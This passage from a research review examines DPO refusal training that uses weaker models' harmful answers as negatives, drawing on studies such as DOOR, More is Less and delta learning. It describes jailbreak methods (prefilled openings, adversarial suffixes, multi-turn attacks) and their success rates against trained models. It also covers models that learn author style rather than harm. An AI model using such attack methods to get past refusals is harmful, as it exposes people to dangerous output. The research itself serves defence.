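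Yan and colleagues start from how the loss changes with the probability of each answer. The derivative for the rejected answer is larger than the one for the chosen answer by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the three-response example, that ratio is 9,000 for the weak negative and 9 for the capable one. The larger ratio exaggerates the weak negative's effect, because a probability of 0.0001 can fall very little further. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues redo the calculation for token logits and find that the two derivatives are on the same scale, which agrees with the equal weights derived above. They maintain that the effects still build up over a whole sequence.

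One test of the idea used a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses, where "on-policy" responses started with a probability of 0.12 and "off-policy" ones with 0.02. Training went best when both responses in a pair started at 0.12. The probability of the right response then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability moved to responses outside the data.

They also trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, to solve math problems. For the on-policy pairs, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and worst. For the off-policy pairs, the chosen answers were the dataset's reference solutions and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, an older and weaker model. The table gives the percentage of test answers that earned full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two test sets.

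| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Baichuan2-33B | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solutions | Baichuan2-33B | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| Baichuan2-33B | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solutions | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

The fourth row is the closest to refusal training with a weak model's harmful answers. Replacing the rejected answers with Qwen's eliminated the 33-billion-parameter model's gain and left the smaller model worse than before training. But the larger model's results don't follow a clear pattern, because it did rather well in the last row, where it had written none of the answers. The smaller model never trained on its own text, only on the larger model's. The rejected answers also differ in more than authorship, since GPT-4 had selected the worst of eight Baichuan solutions,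 while Qwen's were apparently used without selection.

The measured likelihoods may be more informative than the scores. In the larger model, the average log-probability per token barely changed for its own rejected solutions, from −0.363 to −0.367, but fell from −1.120 to −1.433 for Qwen's. Training had much more effect on text that the model was already unlikely to write. A plausible reason is that a model's good and bad solutions share most of their wording, so raising the likelihood of one and lowering that of the other largely cancel out, whereas another author's wording is easy to make less likely.

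The same figures fit the theory poorly in one respect. The chosen answers became less likely only when both the chosen and rejected answers came from Baichuan, the arrangement that worked best. When the rejected answers came from Qwen, the chosen answers became slightly more likely. A drop in the likelihood of the chosen answers is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that the rejected answers were a bad match.

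### Suppressing harm and reinforcing refusal

Zhao and colleagues apply a similar criticism to safety training, arguing that DPO suppresses harmful answers more than it reinforces refusals. DPO gives the two effects equal weight, so the imbalance comes from the margin, which can grow either because the refusal becomes more likely or because the harmful answer becomes less likely. Once the harmful answer's probability has fallen far enough, the shared weight shrinks and the refusal's probability stops rising too, even if it is still fairly low.

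Length probably makes this worse. Δ sums the changes over all the tokens in an answer, and a harmful answer may have 400 tokens where a refusal has 15. If each token of the harmful answer loses only 0.115 in log-probability, the margin reaches 46 and, with β = 0.1, the weight falls to a fiftieth of its starting value, even if the refusal's probability doesn't change. If training lowers the probability of text in an unfamiliar voice more easily, as the Baichuan figures suggest, the weight could shrink sooner with borrowed negatives.

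The proposed fix, DOOR, uses two separate loss terms. The first is ordinary supervised training on the refusal, and its strength doesn't depend on the margin. The second lowers the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference model and fades as that answer becomes unlikely. DOOR also places the first few tokens of a harmful answer after the prompt and trains the model to refuse from there. A weighted version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for switching to a refusal, such as "cannot". Both versions add ordinary helpful examples to preserve the model's other abilities.

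The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B under three kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In the second, an algorithm searches for a string that defeats refusal when added to the prompt. In the third, the attacker leads up to the request over several turns. The training data for all the trained versions, including the one that learned only from refusals, contained harmful openings.

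| Training | Prefilled opening | Adversarial suffix | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.547 | 0.307 | 0.521 |
| Refusals only | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.511 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.133 | 0.521 |
| DOOR | 0.055 | 0.093 | 0.489 |
| W-DOOR | 0.034 | 0.093 | 0.447 |

DPO did about three times worse against prefilled openings than training on refusals alone. The order was the same on Gemma 2 2B, with 0.060 for DPO, 0.010 for refusals only and 0.005 for W-DOOR. Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original model had. Squeezing would produce roughly this effect inside a harmful answer. With W-DOOR, the refusal rate on a test for needless refusals rose from 0.409 to 0.440 on Llama.

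The step from "refusals only" to DOOR adds the push against harmful answers and keeps the rest much the same. It lowered the success rate from 0.071 to 0.055 for prefilled openings and from 0.143 to 0.093 for suffixes. In this setup, then, most of the protection against prefilling came from learning to refuse, which limits how much it could have mattered who wrote the harmful answers. The experiment doesn't vary this. Its harmful answers came from a copy of the target model that the researchers had tuned to comply, so they were probably fairly close to what the target model would write. DPO still worked poorly with them, so text the model would not write can't be the whole explanation for DPO's weakness in refusal training.

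### Checking a borrowed completion

A developer who wants to know how foreign a borrowed answer is can score it with the target model before training. The score is the average log-probability per token once the model has been given a compliant opening:

$$\bar{\ell}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})$$

Here *o* is the opening, *T* is the number of tokens in the rest of the answer, and *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the text between the opening and token *t*. The opening stands in for the model complying, so the score mostly leaves out how unlikely the model is to start complying. Dividing by *T* makes answers of different lengths comparable. The baseline is the score of the target model's own harmful completions after the same opening.

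The Baichuan figures give an idea of the scale, although they come from mathematics, where the solutions needed no compliant opening. The 33-billion-parameter model gave its own solutions an average log-probability of about −0.36 per token, and Qwen's −1.12 to −1.15. For a typical token, that is a probability of about 70% in its own solutions and about 33% in Qwen's.

Some training methods already use this quantity, without the opening, to decide how strongly to train against a completion. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reduces the weight of DPO's rejected-answer term when the model's average log-probability for that answer is low. With a 72-billion-parameter model that describes images, the method scored 142.6 on a standard caption metric, compared with 136.9 for DPO. It also changed the supervised stage and favoured negatives from the model itself,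 so the gain can't all be attributed to the weighting. The result is still evidence from a much larger model than most in this literature, though on a task unrelated to refusal.

Researchers have no agreed score below which a completion counts as too unlike what the model would write. The default gate in Mouiche and Bahi's method starts to reduce a completion's effect on training when a typical token's probability falls to around 10%, a score of −2.3. With that setting, Qwen's solutions would have had nearly their full effect, even though they were plainly unlike Baichuan's own.

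The average can also hide the tokens that matter. If 399 tokens score −0.5 and one scores −12, the average is −0.53, yet the whole procedure may depend on that one token. Mouiche and Bahi's alternative uses the least probable tenth of the tokens, and it worked a little better in their comparison on Pythia-410M. The average is also affected by length, because the model conditions each prediction on the borrowed text so far. After a few paragraphs it predicts the author's habits better, so a long borrowed answer looks more like the model's own writing than its opening did.

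More seriously, a weak model's vague advice is easy to predict, so it could score better than a frontier model's precise instructions. Since the check scores each completion separately, a dataset can also pass without any example of the most dangerous kind of answer the target model can write.

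## Learning the author's style instead of the harm

Scoring completions one at a time also misses patterns across the whole dataset, most obviously authorship. If one model writes every refusal and another writes every harmful answer, the target model can lower its DPO loss by making text in the second model's style less likely, regardless of content, so a falling loss doesn't show that the target has learned to avoid harm. Because the target writes harmful answers in its own style, training may do little to suppress them.

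*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes the same problem with flattery. When the chosen answers in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model learns to score agreement higher and then misranks test pairs in which the better answer disagrees.

Some datasets have a single author for each label. In decoupled refusal training, GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the safe answers and a tuned Llama 3 8B wrote the harmful ones. Benchmarks can have the same flaw. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests reward models, has 284 pairs for requests that should be refused. GPT-4o wrote all the refusals, and an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote all the harmful answers. A reward model that had learned only to prefer GPT-4o's style could get all 284 pairs right.

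### How easy it is to recognise the author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chat systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written a response. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. According to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), much cruder classifiers also work on this task. One that used only words and pairs of words reached 85.5%, and one that used only formatting marks reached 73.1%.

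Removing the obvious cues makes little difference. On four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the main classifier reached 96.3% accuracy. It still reached 93.0% when Sun and colleagues told the models to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they asked for plain text without formatting.

Using a closely related model helps more, but only up to a point. The classifier distinguished Qwen2.5 7B from Qwen2.5 72B 83.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. It distinguished the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B from its instruction-tuned version 96.8% of the time, so post-training alone can change a model's style a great deal. A helpful-only sibling probably differs less from the target than that, because both have been through post-training, but a classifier could still tell them apart by style. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B were the hardest two models to tell apart, at 63.1%, not much above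 the classifier's best result of 59.6% on samples from a single model under different settings. All of these texts were answers to ordinary prompts or continuations of web text, so the figures for harmful answers could be different.

### A formula for two fixed authors

The formula used in the earlier bullet-point example comes from a calculation by Curci and colleagues. Suppose the model that writes the refusals uses some marker, such as bold type, in 80% of its answers, and the model that writes the harmful answers uses it in 10%. Someone who sees only the marker has to guess which answer in each pair is the chosen one. The best strategy is to pick the answer with the marker if only one has it, and to toss a coin otherwise.

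The marker appears only in the chosen answer in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of pairs, and the guess is then right. It appears only in the rejected answer in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of pairs, and the guess is wrong. The coin decides the other 26% and gets half of them right. In total, the marker predicts the label 72 + 13 = 85% of the time. With *p<sub>c</sub>* and *p<sub>r</sub>* for the marker's frequency in the chosen and rejected authors' writing, the terms simplify to

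$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

Dataset size doesn't appear in the formula, so a million pairs from these two authors are as biased as a thousand.

An average over the whole dataset can hide the bias. Suppose the refusals' author uses the marker in 80% of its answers about chemistry and 10% of those about hacking, while the other author has these rates reversed. If the topics are equally common, both authors use the marker 45% of the time overall, and the formula gives 50%, no better than chance. But within each topic, the marker predicts the label correctly 85% of the time, and the model can condition on the topic, which is in the prompt.

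Pan and colleagues reverse the two authors' roles on harmless prompts, so in their data, too, authorship predicts the label only when combined with whether the prompt is harmful. To use the shortcut, the model has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is most of what refusal training is meant to teach. The reversal therefore removes much of the danger, although the model still doesn't have to learn anything about what makes an answer harmful.

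Taking the answers from a pool of models also weakens the cue. The frequencies in the formula then become averages over the models that wrote the chosen answers and over those that wrote the rejected ones. If each model writes the same share of the chosen answers as of the rejected ones, the averages match and the accuracy is 50%.

Refusal data makes that balance hard to reach, because permissive models supply most of the harmful answers and cautious ones most of the refusals. In the earlier invented five-model example, the permissive model supplies about seven in ten of the unsafe candidates but only about one in nine of the safe ones. If the permissive model uses the marker in 80% of its answers and the others use it in 10%, the marker predicts the label about 71% of the time for randomly drawn pairs of candidates. That is below 85% but still well above the 50% expected by chance. The five-model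 recipe in *Nemotron 3 Nano* could have a similar imbalance.

*ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a safety dataset for models that read images, also gets its answers from several models, partly to rely less on any one model's style. Reward models score all the answers to each of its 53,101 queries. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is picked at random from the rest. A model that usually scores highest will therefore still write more of the chosen answers than of the rejected ones.

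### Incompetence as a feature

A weak model's harmful answers may also be poor in quality. Suppose 70% of them contain an obvious error or a step too vague to follow, compared with 5% of the refusals, which are short and have little room for either. By the formula, whether an answer has such a flaw then predicts its label 82.5% of the time. A model trained on these pairs could learn to associate harm with poor quality. A fluent, correct harmful answer, the kind that matters most with a frontier model, would lack the flaws that marked the rejected answers in training.

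Curci and colleagues divide features into those a model should learn to prefer, such as correctness and safety, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. Competence can belong to either group, depending on what the data is meant to teach. In ordinary preference data, a developer wants the model to prefer correct answers. But correctness is a spurious sign of harmlessness, and even a backwards one, because working instructions for something dangerous are worse than botched ones. Adding ordinary helpfulness pairs to the data wouldn't correct this, since they also reward competence.

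The model probably learns to use both refusal and incompetence to tell the two answers apart. It doesn't need incompetence, which predicts the label on harmful prompts 82.5% of the time, because whether an answer refuses or complies predicts it 100% of the time. If the model learned only to refuse, the quality of the harmful answers would hardly matter. But training doesn't always find the single best predictor. Each step changes whatever features help to separate the two answers, and the steps shrink as the margin grows. How much of what the model learns is about incompetence has to be measured, and there seems to be no direct test of it with harmful answers.

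Some indirect evidence suggests that safety can depend on style. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on data with particular style patterns became more vulnerable to jailbreaks written in the same style. Its remedy is to add a small amount of safety data in matching styles. But the paper studies the style of the fine-tuning data and the requests, not the style of rejected answers in DPO.

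### Training on a single pair of authors

Curci and colleagues tested their account on general tasks: instruction following, mathematics, coding and factual questions. They started from a preference dataset in which many models had written the answers and a judge model had ranked them. They kept the prompts but had Qwen3-4B write every chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. Always preferring the larger model's answer comes from delta learning, the idea that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even when both are worse than its own.

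They then trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the original data improved all six. Data from the single pair improved three by less and made the other three worse. The gap was largest for Qwen1.5-7B, which gained 1.1 points with the original data and lost 3.0 with the single pair. Data from other pairs of authors, including one whose chosen responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model, did only slightly better.

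During training, reward accuracy was about 27 points higher with the single pairs than with the original data. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which the target has moved more towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. The models were evidently learning something that predicted the labels but helped little on the benchmarks.

Length could explain part of this for some pairs. Qwen3-4B's answer was longer in 82% of cases, by a median of 510 characters. But the OLMo2 7B and 1B pair showed no such difference in length and also trained poorly. Curci and colleagues therefore took two of the author pairs and described each answer to a set of school mathematics problems by 11 formatting features, excluding length. Using only these features, a simple classifier ranked a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% of the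 time for the other.

These results fit the shortcut explanation but don't prove it, because the original data and the single-pair data differ both in the judge and in the models that wrote the answers. To separate these two factors, the researchers had nine models write the answers and removed the judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always labelled the higher-tier model's answer as chosen. The table gives the average change in benchmark score, in percentage points.

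| Trained model | Single pairs (average) | Nine authors, no judge | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Adding more authors helped three of the four models but closed only part of the gap. The design may explain why. A top-tier answer is always chosen, a bottom-tier answer is always rejected, and a middle-tier answer is chosen only over a bottom-tier one. A model that could recognise all nine authors could therefore still label every pair correctly from style alone, although nine styles are harder to learn than two. For refusal training, this suggests that the same models should write both the refusals and the harmful answers, and that simply adding more models is a weaker remedy.

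Curci and colleagues didn't test safety. They expect their mechanism to hold above 8 billion parameters because their formula doesn't depend on model size. But the formula only describes how predictive a cue is, not whether a larger model relies on that cue or on the better signal available alongside it.

### *More is Less*

The main safety experiment on this question is *More is Less*, in which Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first gave each model supervised training on 50,000 general samples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then applied DPO using the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts each time, but with answers from seven combinations of sources.

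In three of the combinations, the target model wrote the rejected answer. The chosen answer was the one human annotators preferred in the dataset, one from GPT-4o, or one from a larger open model. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a set written by six small models, by eleven models including GPT-4o, or by the target model alone. The last combination used the dataset's original pairs, in which both answers came from the Alpaca family.

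For the test, the models answered the first 100 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
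| Dataset's preferred answer | Target's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | Target's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger open model | Target's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Best of six small models | Worst of the six | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
| Best of eleven models | Worst of the eleven | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Dataset's preferred answer | Dataset's other answer | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
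| Target's best | Target's worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

Training on the target's own pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models. The three combinations that set another author's chosen answers against the target's own rejected ones gave the highest rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original human-labelled pairs fell between these, at 27%. The order was much the same with prompts from HH-RLHF, but it didn't appear on general tasks. When Wang and colleagues used general prompts in place of harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 on five standard tests, wherever the answers came from.

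The first and sixth rows bear most directly on borrowed harmful answers, because they have the same chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. An Alpaca model wrote the rejected answers in the sixth row, and the target model wrote its own in the first. Switching from Alpaca's to the target's own raised the attack success rate on every model, including from 27% to 64% on Llama 3.1 8B. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of what we would expect if borrowed rejected answers were the problem. The target's own rejected answers did harm when the chosen answers came from another source, which fits the idea that a mismatch within the pair matters more than distance from the target.

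### Linear separability

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared two of the combinations more closely. When GPT-4o's answers were paired against the target's own, the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. When both answers came from the target, the loss declined slowly and stayed fairly high. By the gradient formula, a pair with a loss of 0.01 has about a fiftieth of its starting weight, so once the loss was near zero, the model could learn very little more from the rest of the data.

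They also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Such a classifier adds up weighted features of a text and compares the total with a threshold, and two groups it can tell apart are called linearly separable. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the target's almost perfectly, but its scores for the target's best and worst answers overlapped.

The attack success rate was lowest at moderate separability across all six models and seven combinations. Wang and colleagues attribute this to very separable pairs letting the model rely on superficial cues, and barely separable pairs carrying too weak a safety signal. An earlier paper, *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), supports the point about barely separable pairs. It found that a safety reward model got worse when its training data included PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which both answers were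 safe or both were unsafe.

The first half is harder to establish, because refusals and harmful answers are easy to separate by content alone. The 42 points in the comparison also come from only seven kinds of data, which differ in other ways besides separability.

Wang and colleagues tried to find the superficial cue and failed. They started with preferred answers from the dataset and rejected answers from the target itself, which gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting such as list symbols and speaker labels, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 prompts, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance would produce.

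The failure doesn't rule out an author cue. Sun and colleagues could still recognise authors more than 90% of the time after limiting length or formatting, so text that has lost one of those cues still has plenty of others. Wang and colleagues also removed the cues only one at a time. But the failure is equally consistent with a cause unrelated to style.

### Other explanations for the gap

The most troubling alternative explanation is that many of the labels were wrong. In the three worst combinations, the target model's own answer was always labeled as worse, and no judge checked whether it was. After 50,000 samples of safety training, the target presumably refused some of the prompts, and DPO would then have trained it against those refusals.

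PKU-SafeRLHF labels the safer of two answers as chosen, even when both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked 43,452 of its pairs with GPT-4o-mini and found that the chosen answer was unsafe in 82.2% of them. In HH-RLHF, the rejected answer was safe in 87.2% of 49,388 pairs. Across both datasets, only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs checked had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one.

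If Wang's sample of PKU-SafeRLHF was similar, the combination in the table's first row often trained the target model to prefer Alpaca's harmful answer to its own, which may have been a refusal. That could explain a high attack success rate even if the model learned no shortcut. Alpaca's harmful answers can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o's answers were presumably much safer and the results with them were nearly as bad. In both cases, training may have suppressed the target's own refusals.

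Another explanation is that models learn better from their own text. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the same family of safety data, where both answers in each pair come from Alpaca models, so authorship does little to predict which one is preferred. Even so, only 55.4% of the model's answers were safe after DPO. Generating new answers and labelling them with a reward model raised the safety rate to about that of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Since the original pairs had no strong author cue to remove, the improvement must have come from something else, such as fresher text or cleaner labels.

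*Safety for Whom?* (2026) gives a related reason, that safety answers from outside the model may pull it away from its usual way of responding. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute overfitting in safety DPO to the model understanding one answer in a pair better than the other. This could explain some of the same results even if authorship itself has no effect.

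The table's cleanest comparison is between its fifth and last rows, because a reward model chose the labels in both. Averaged over the six models, the attack success rate was 22% when the answers came from eleven models and 14% when they came only from the target. This gap is much smaller than the one between 16% and 56% on Llama 3.1 8B, and it is probably a better estimate of how much text from other models raises the attack success rate when the data is labelled correctly.

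Even this difference depends on the measure. With 100 prompts, a rate near 20% is uncertain by about plus or minus 8 points, although the target's own pairs came out ahead on all six models. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. By that measure, the eleven-model pool was best or tied for best on every model, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the target's own pairs.

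The two measures can differ widely. Mistral 7B v0.1, trained on the human-labelled pairs, had a rate of 90% by keywords and 4% by GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o is probably the better judge, because a model can decline in words that aren't on the list, and models trained partly on GPT-4o's answers may have picked up the stock phrases. But an answer can get GPT-4o's top score of 5 without being dangerous. In one published example, GPT-4o gave a 5 to a response to a request for a hacking script, though the response only described what such a script would do and contained no code.

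### The Llama 3 report

Meta's experience seems to contradict the separability finding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states that safety DPO worked particularly well when the two responses in a pair were "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space". An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists, and orthogonal texts are roughly unrelated. By this account, the two responses should be far apart. The paper makes the claim in a single sentence, gives no measurement or comparison, and doesn't name the embedding. However, the claim comes from work on models with up to 405 billion parameters, far larger than any in the experiments above.

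The two findings are compatible because orthogonality describes a single pair, while linear separability describes whether all the pairs in a dataset differ in the same direction. For example, in a two-dimensional embedding, one pair could have its chosen answer at (1, 0) and its rejected answer at (0, 1), and a second pair could have the positions swapped. Both pairs are orthogonal, but no classifier can separate chosen from rejected answers because each point has both labels. When one author writes every refusal and another writes every harmful answer, the difference between the two authors adds the same direction to every pair.

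Meta's preference data included adversarial prompts and borderline ones, which look harmful but aren't. If the better response to a borderline prompt was usually helpful, refusals appeared among both the preferred and the rejected responses, much as they did in Pan's data. That would have kept the responses in each pair far apart without letting one direction predict all the labels. The report doesn't describe the pairs in enough detail to confirm this.

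Other work also supports contrast within a pair. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO on 5,406 filtered contrastive pairs gave better results for Llama 3.1 8B than DPO on the larger preference set. Meta reports that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter ones to reach comparable safety, so it adjusted the mix for each size. Findings about data at 8 billion parameters may therefore not hold at 70 billion, let alone at the frontier.

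### The combination that is missing

When refusal training uses the target model's own refusal as the chosen response and a weaker model's harmful answer as the rejected one, the setup is the reverse of the worst combinations in *More is Less*. None of the paper's seven combinations tests that case on its own.

By Curci's formula, the author cue is equally strong whether the rejected text is the target's own or borrowed, because only the size of the difference counts, but the consequences could be quite different. If the target's own text is always rejected, the shortcut moves the target away from its own style, including the style of its refusals. If the borrowed text is rejected, the target instead moves away from a style it hardly uses, which wastes the negative example and lets the loss fall too early but doesn't train away anything the target needs. The result might be close to training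 on refusals alone, which did fairly well in the DOOR experiments. This is an inference, and the attack success rates of 50% and more in Wang's table shouldn't be read as an estimate for borrowed negatives.

One could check for the shortcut without a new training method. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) has a similar problem, in that a model may have learned one fixed sentence instead of learning to refuse. This problem is plausible in practice. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) trained models to refuse attacks on software tools, using 4,410 pairs in which the chosen answer to every attack was the same refusal message. By its strictest measure, the best model failed to refuse two-thirds of the test attacks, but it is unclear whether the fixed message caused this because there was no comparison with varied refusals.

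The check in *Adversarial Self-Distillation* measures how likely each model is to produce a fixed set of texts, without generating new ones. The set includes the refusals the model usually gives, other models' refusals and some generic ones. If only the model's usual refusals have become more likely, it has learned their wording rather than learning to refuse, which would make all the refusals more likely.

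The same approach would work on harmful answers. A developer could take harmful and harmless answers written by the borrowed author, a capable model and the target itself, all to prompts outside the training data, and measure how much training lowered the probability of each. If the borrowed author's harmless answers fell about as much as its harmful ones, the model would have learned to avoid the author. If harmful answers fell further than harmless ones for every author, it would have learned something about harm. Adding deliberately clumsy harmful answers from the capable model would test whether the target had learned to avoid incompetence instead. These tests need only token probabilities, so a frontier developer with a helpful-only model could run them with little effort.

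## Evidence that weaker models' completions can teach a stronger model

The best argument for using weaker models' completions is delta learning, in which a stronger model learns from the difference in quality between two weak answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this on general tasks in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. If refusal training works the same way, the harmful completions only have to be clearly worse than the refusals, whether or not they resemble what a frontier model would write.

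Geng and colleagues looked for cases where preference training takes a model beyond the chosen answers, even though those answers are no better than what the model already writes and imitating them doesn't help. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer written by a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Supervised training on the remaining chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, while preference training with DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with supervised training and rose to 59.0 with DPO.

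In another of their experiments, the target, again Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the chosen answers and Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones, an arrangement that *More is Less* left out. Refusal training might similarly pair a model's own refusals with a weaker model's harmful answers. The target's average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas it fell to 62.7 with supervised training on its own answers and to 63.2 with the labels reversed. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the weaker model's text evidently did no damage as the rejected answers.

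### Going beyond both examples

In a test with bold headings, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised the average to 81.1, because the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, DPO hardly changed the average.

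The reversed pairs are more relevant to refusal training. When Geng and colleagues trained the model to prefer answers with two headings over answers with three, its average number of headings fell from 5.9 to 1.1, although the rejected answers had only about half as many headings as the model's own. If harmfulness behaved the same way, training against a weak model's less dangerous answers would also suppress the target model's more dangerous ones. This is probably the best experimental support for using weaker models' harmful completions. However, headings are much the same whichever model writes them, while a capable model's harmful answer may contain knowledge that the weak model lacks.

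Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that helps to explain the overshoot. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, π<sub>w</sub> and π<sub>l</sub>. If DPO reaches the lowest possible loss, the trained model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

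The model therefore learns the ratio between the two distributions, not the chosen distribution. Suppose the number of headings follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for counts), with a mean of three in the chosen answers and two in the rejected ones. Each extra heading then multiplies the ratio by 1.5. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so each extra heading makes the ideal model favour an answer by a further factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, relative to the reference model. This preference keeps growing past three headings, the average in the chosen answers.

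Geng and colleagues also prove a version of delta learning for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per input feature. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels over a worse teacher's. On average, each training step moves the student's weights in the direction of the better teacher's weights minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to equal length. The better teacher's weights point closer to the correct weights, so this difference points partly towards the correct weights even when both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' errors could still reinforce the student's own, but this rarely happens with many features. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 features.

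This guarantee weakens as the student improves. With the same teachers and a student that is 99% accurate, the formula requires about 300 million features. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so delta learning might work with far fewer. Even so, the theory gives less reason to expect delta learning to work when the student is much better than both teachers, as a frontier model would be.

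### From experiments to released models

Delta learning also works at the scale of a full training recipe. The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for Tülu 3, its family of open models, from 271,000 prompts, using answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and scores from GPT-4o that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting checkpoint, an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised training only. They had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, and used no judge to score them.

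The target's average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 57.5. Even pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models, which scored 45.8 and 34.3, raised the target to 59.3. Curci and colleagues got much smaller gains from single pairs of authors on other models, so the method doesn't always work this well.

The same institute then used delta learning in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that Olmo 3's DPO data includes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Another 125,000 pairs came from a pool of 23 open models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Olmo 3's developers found that making the rejected answers worse helped. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, only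 the model that wrote the rejected answers was weaker than the model being trained. This case is therefore closer to refusal training than Geng's, in which the models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers were both weak.

Making the rejected answer worse helps only up to a point. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu checkpoint on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Benchmark scores rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made the checkpoint worse than before training. In those pairings, both answers were much better than the checkpoint's own, and DPO made both less likely.

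### What happened to safety

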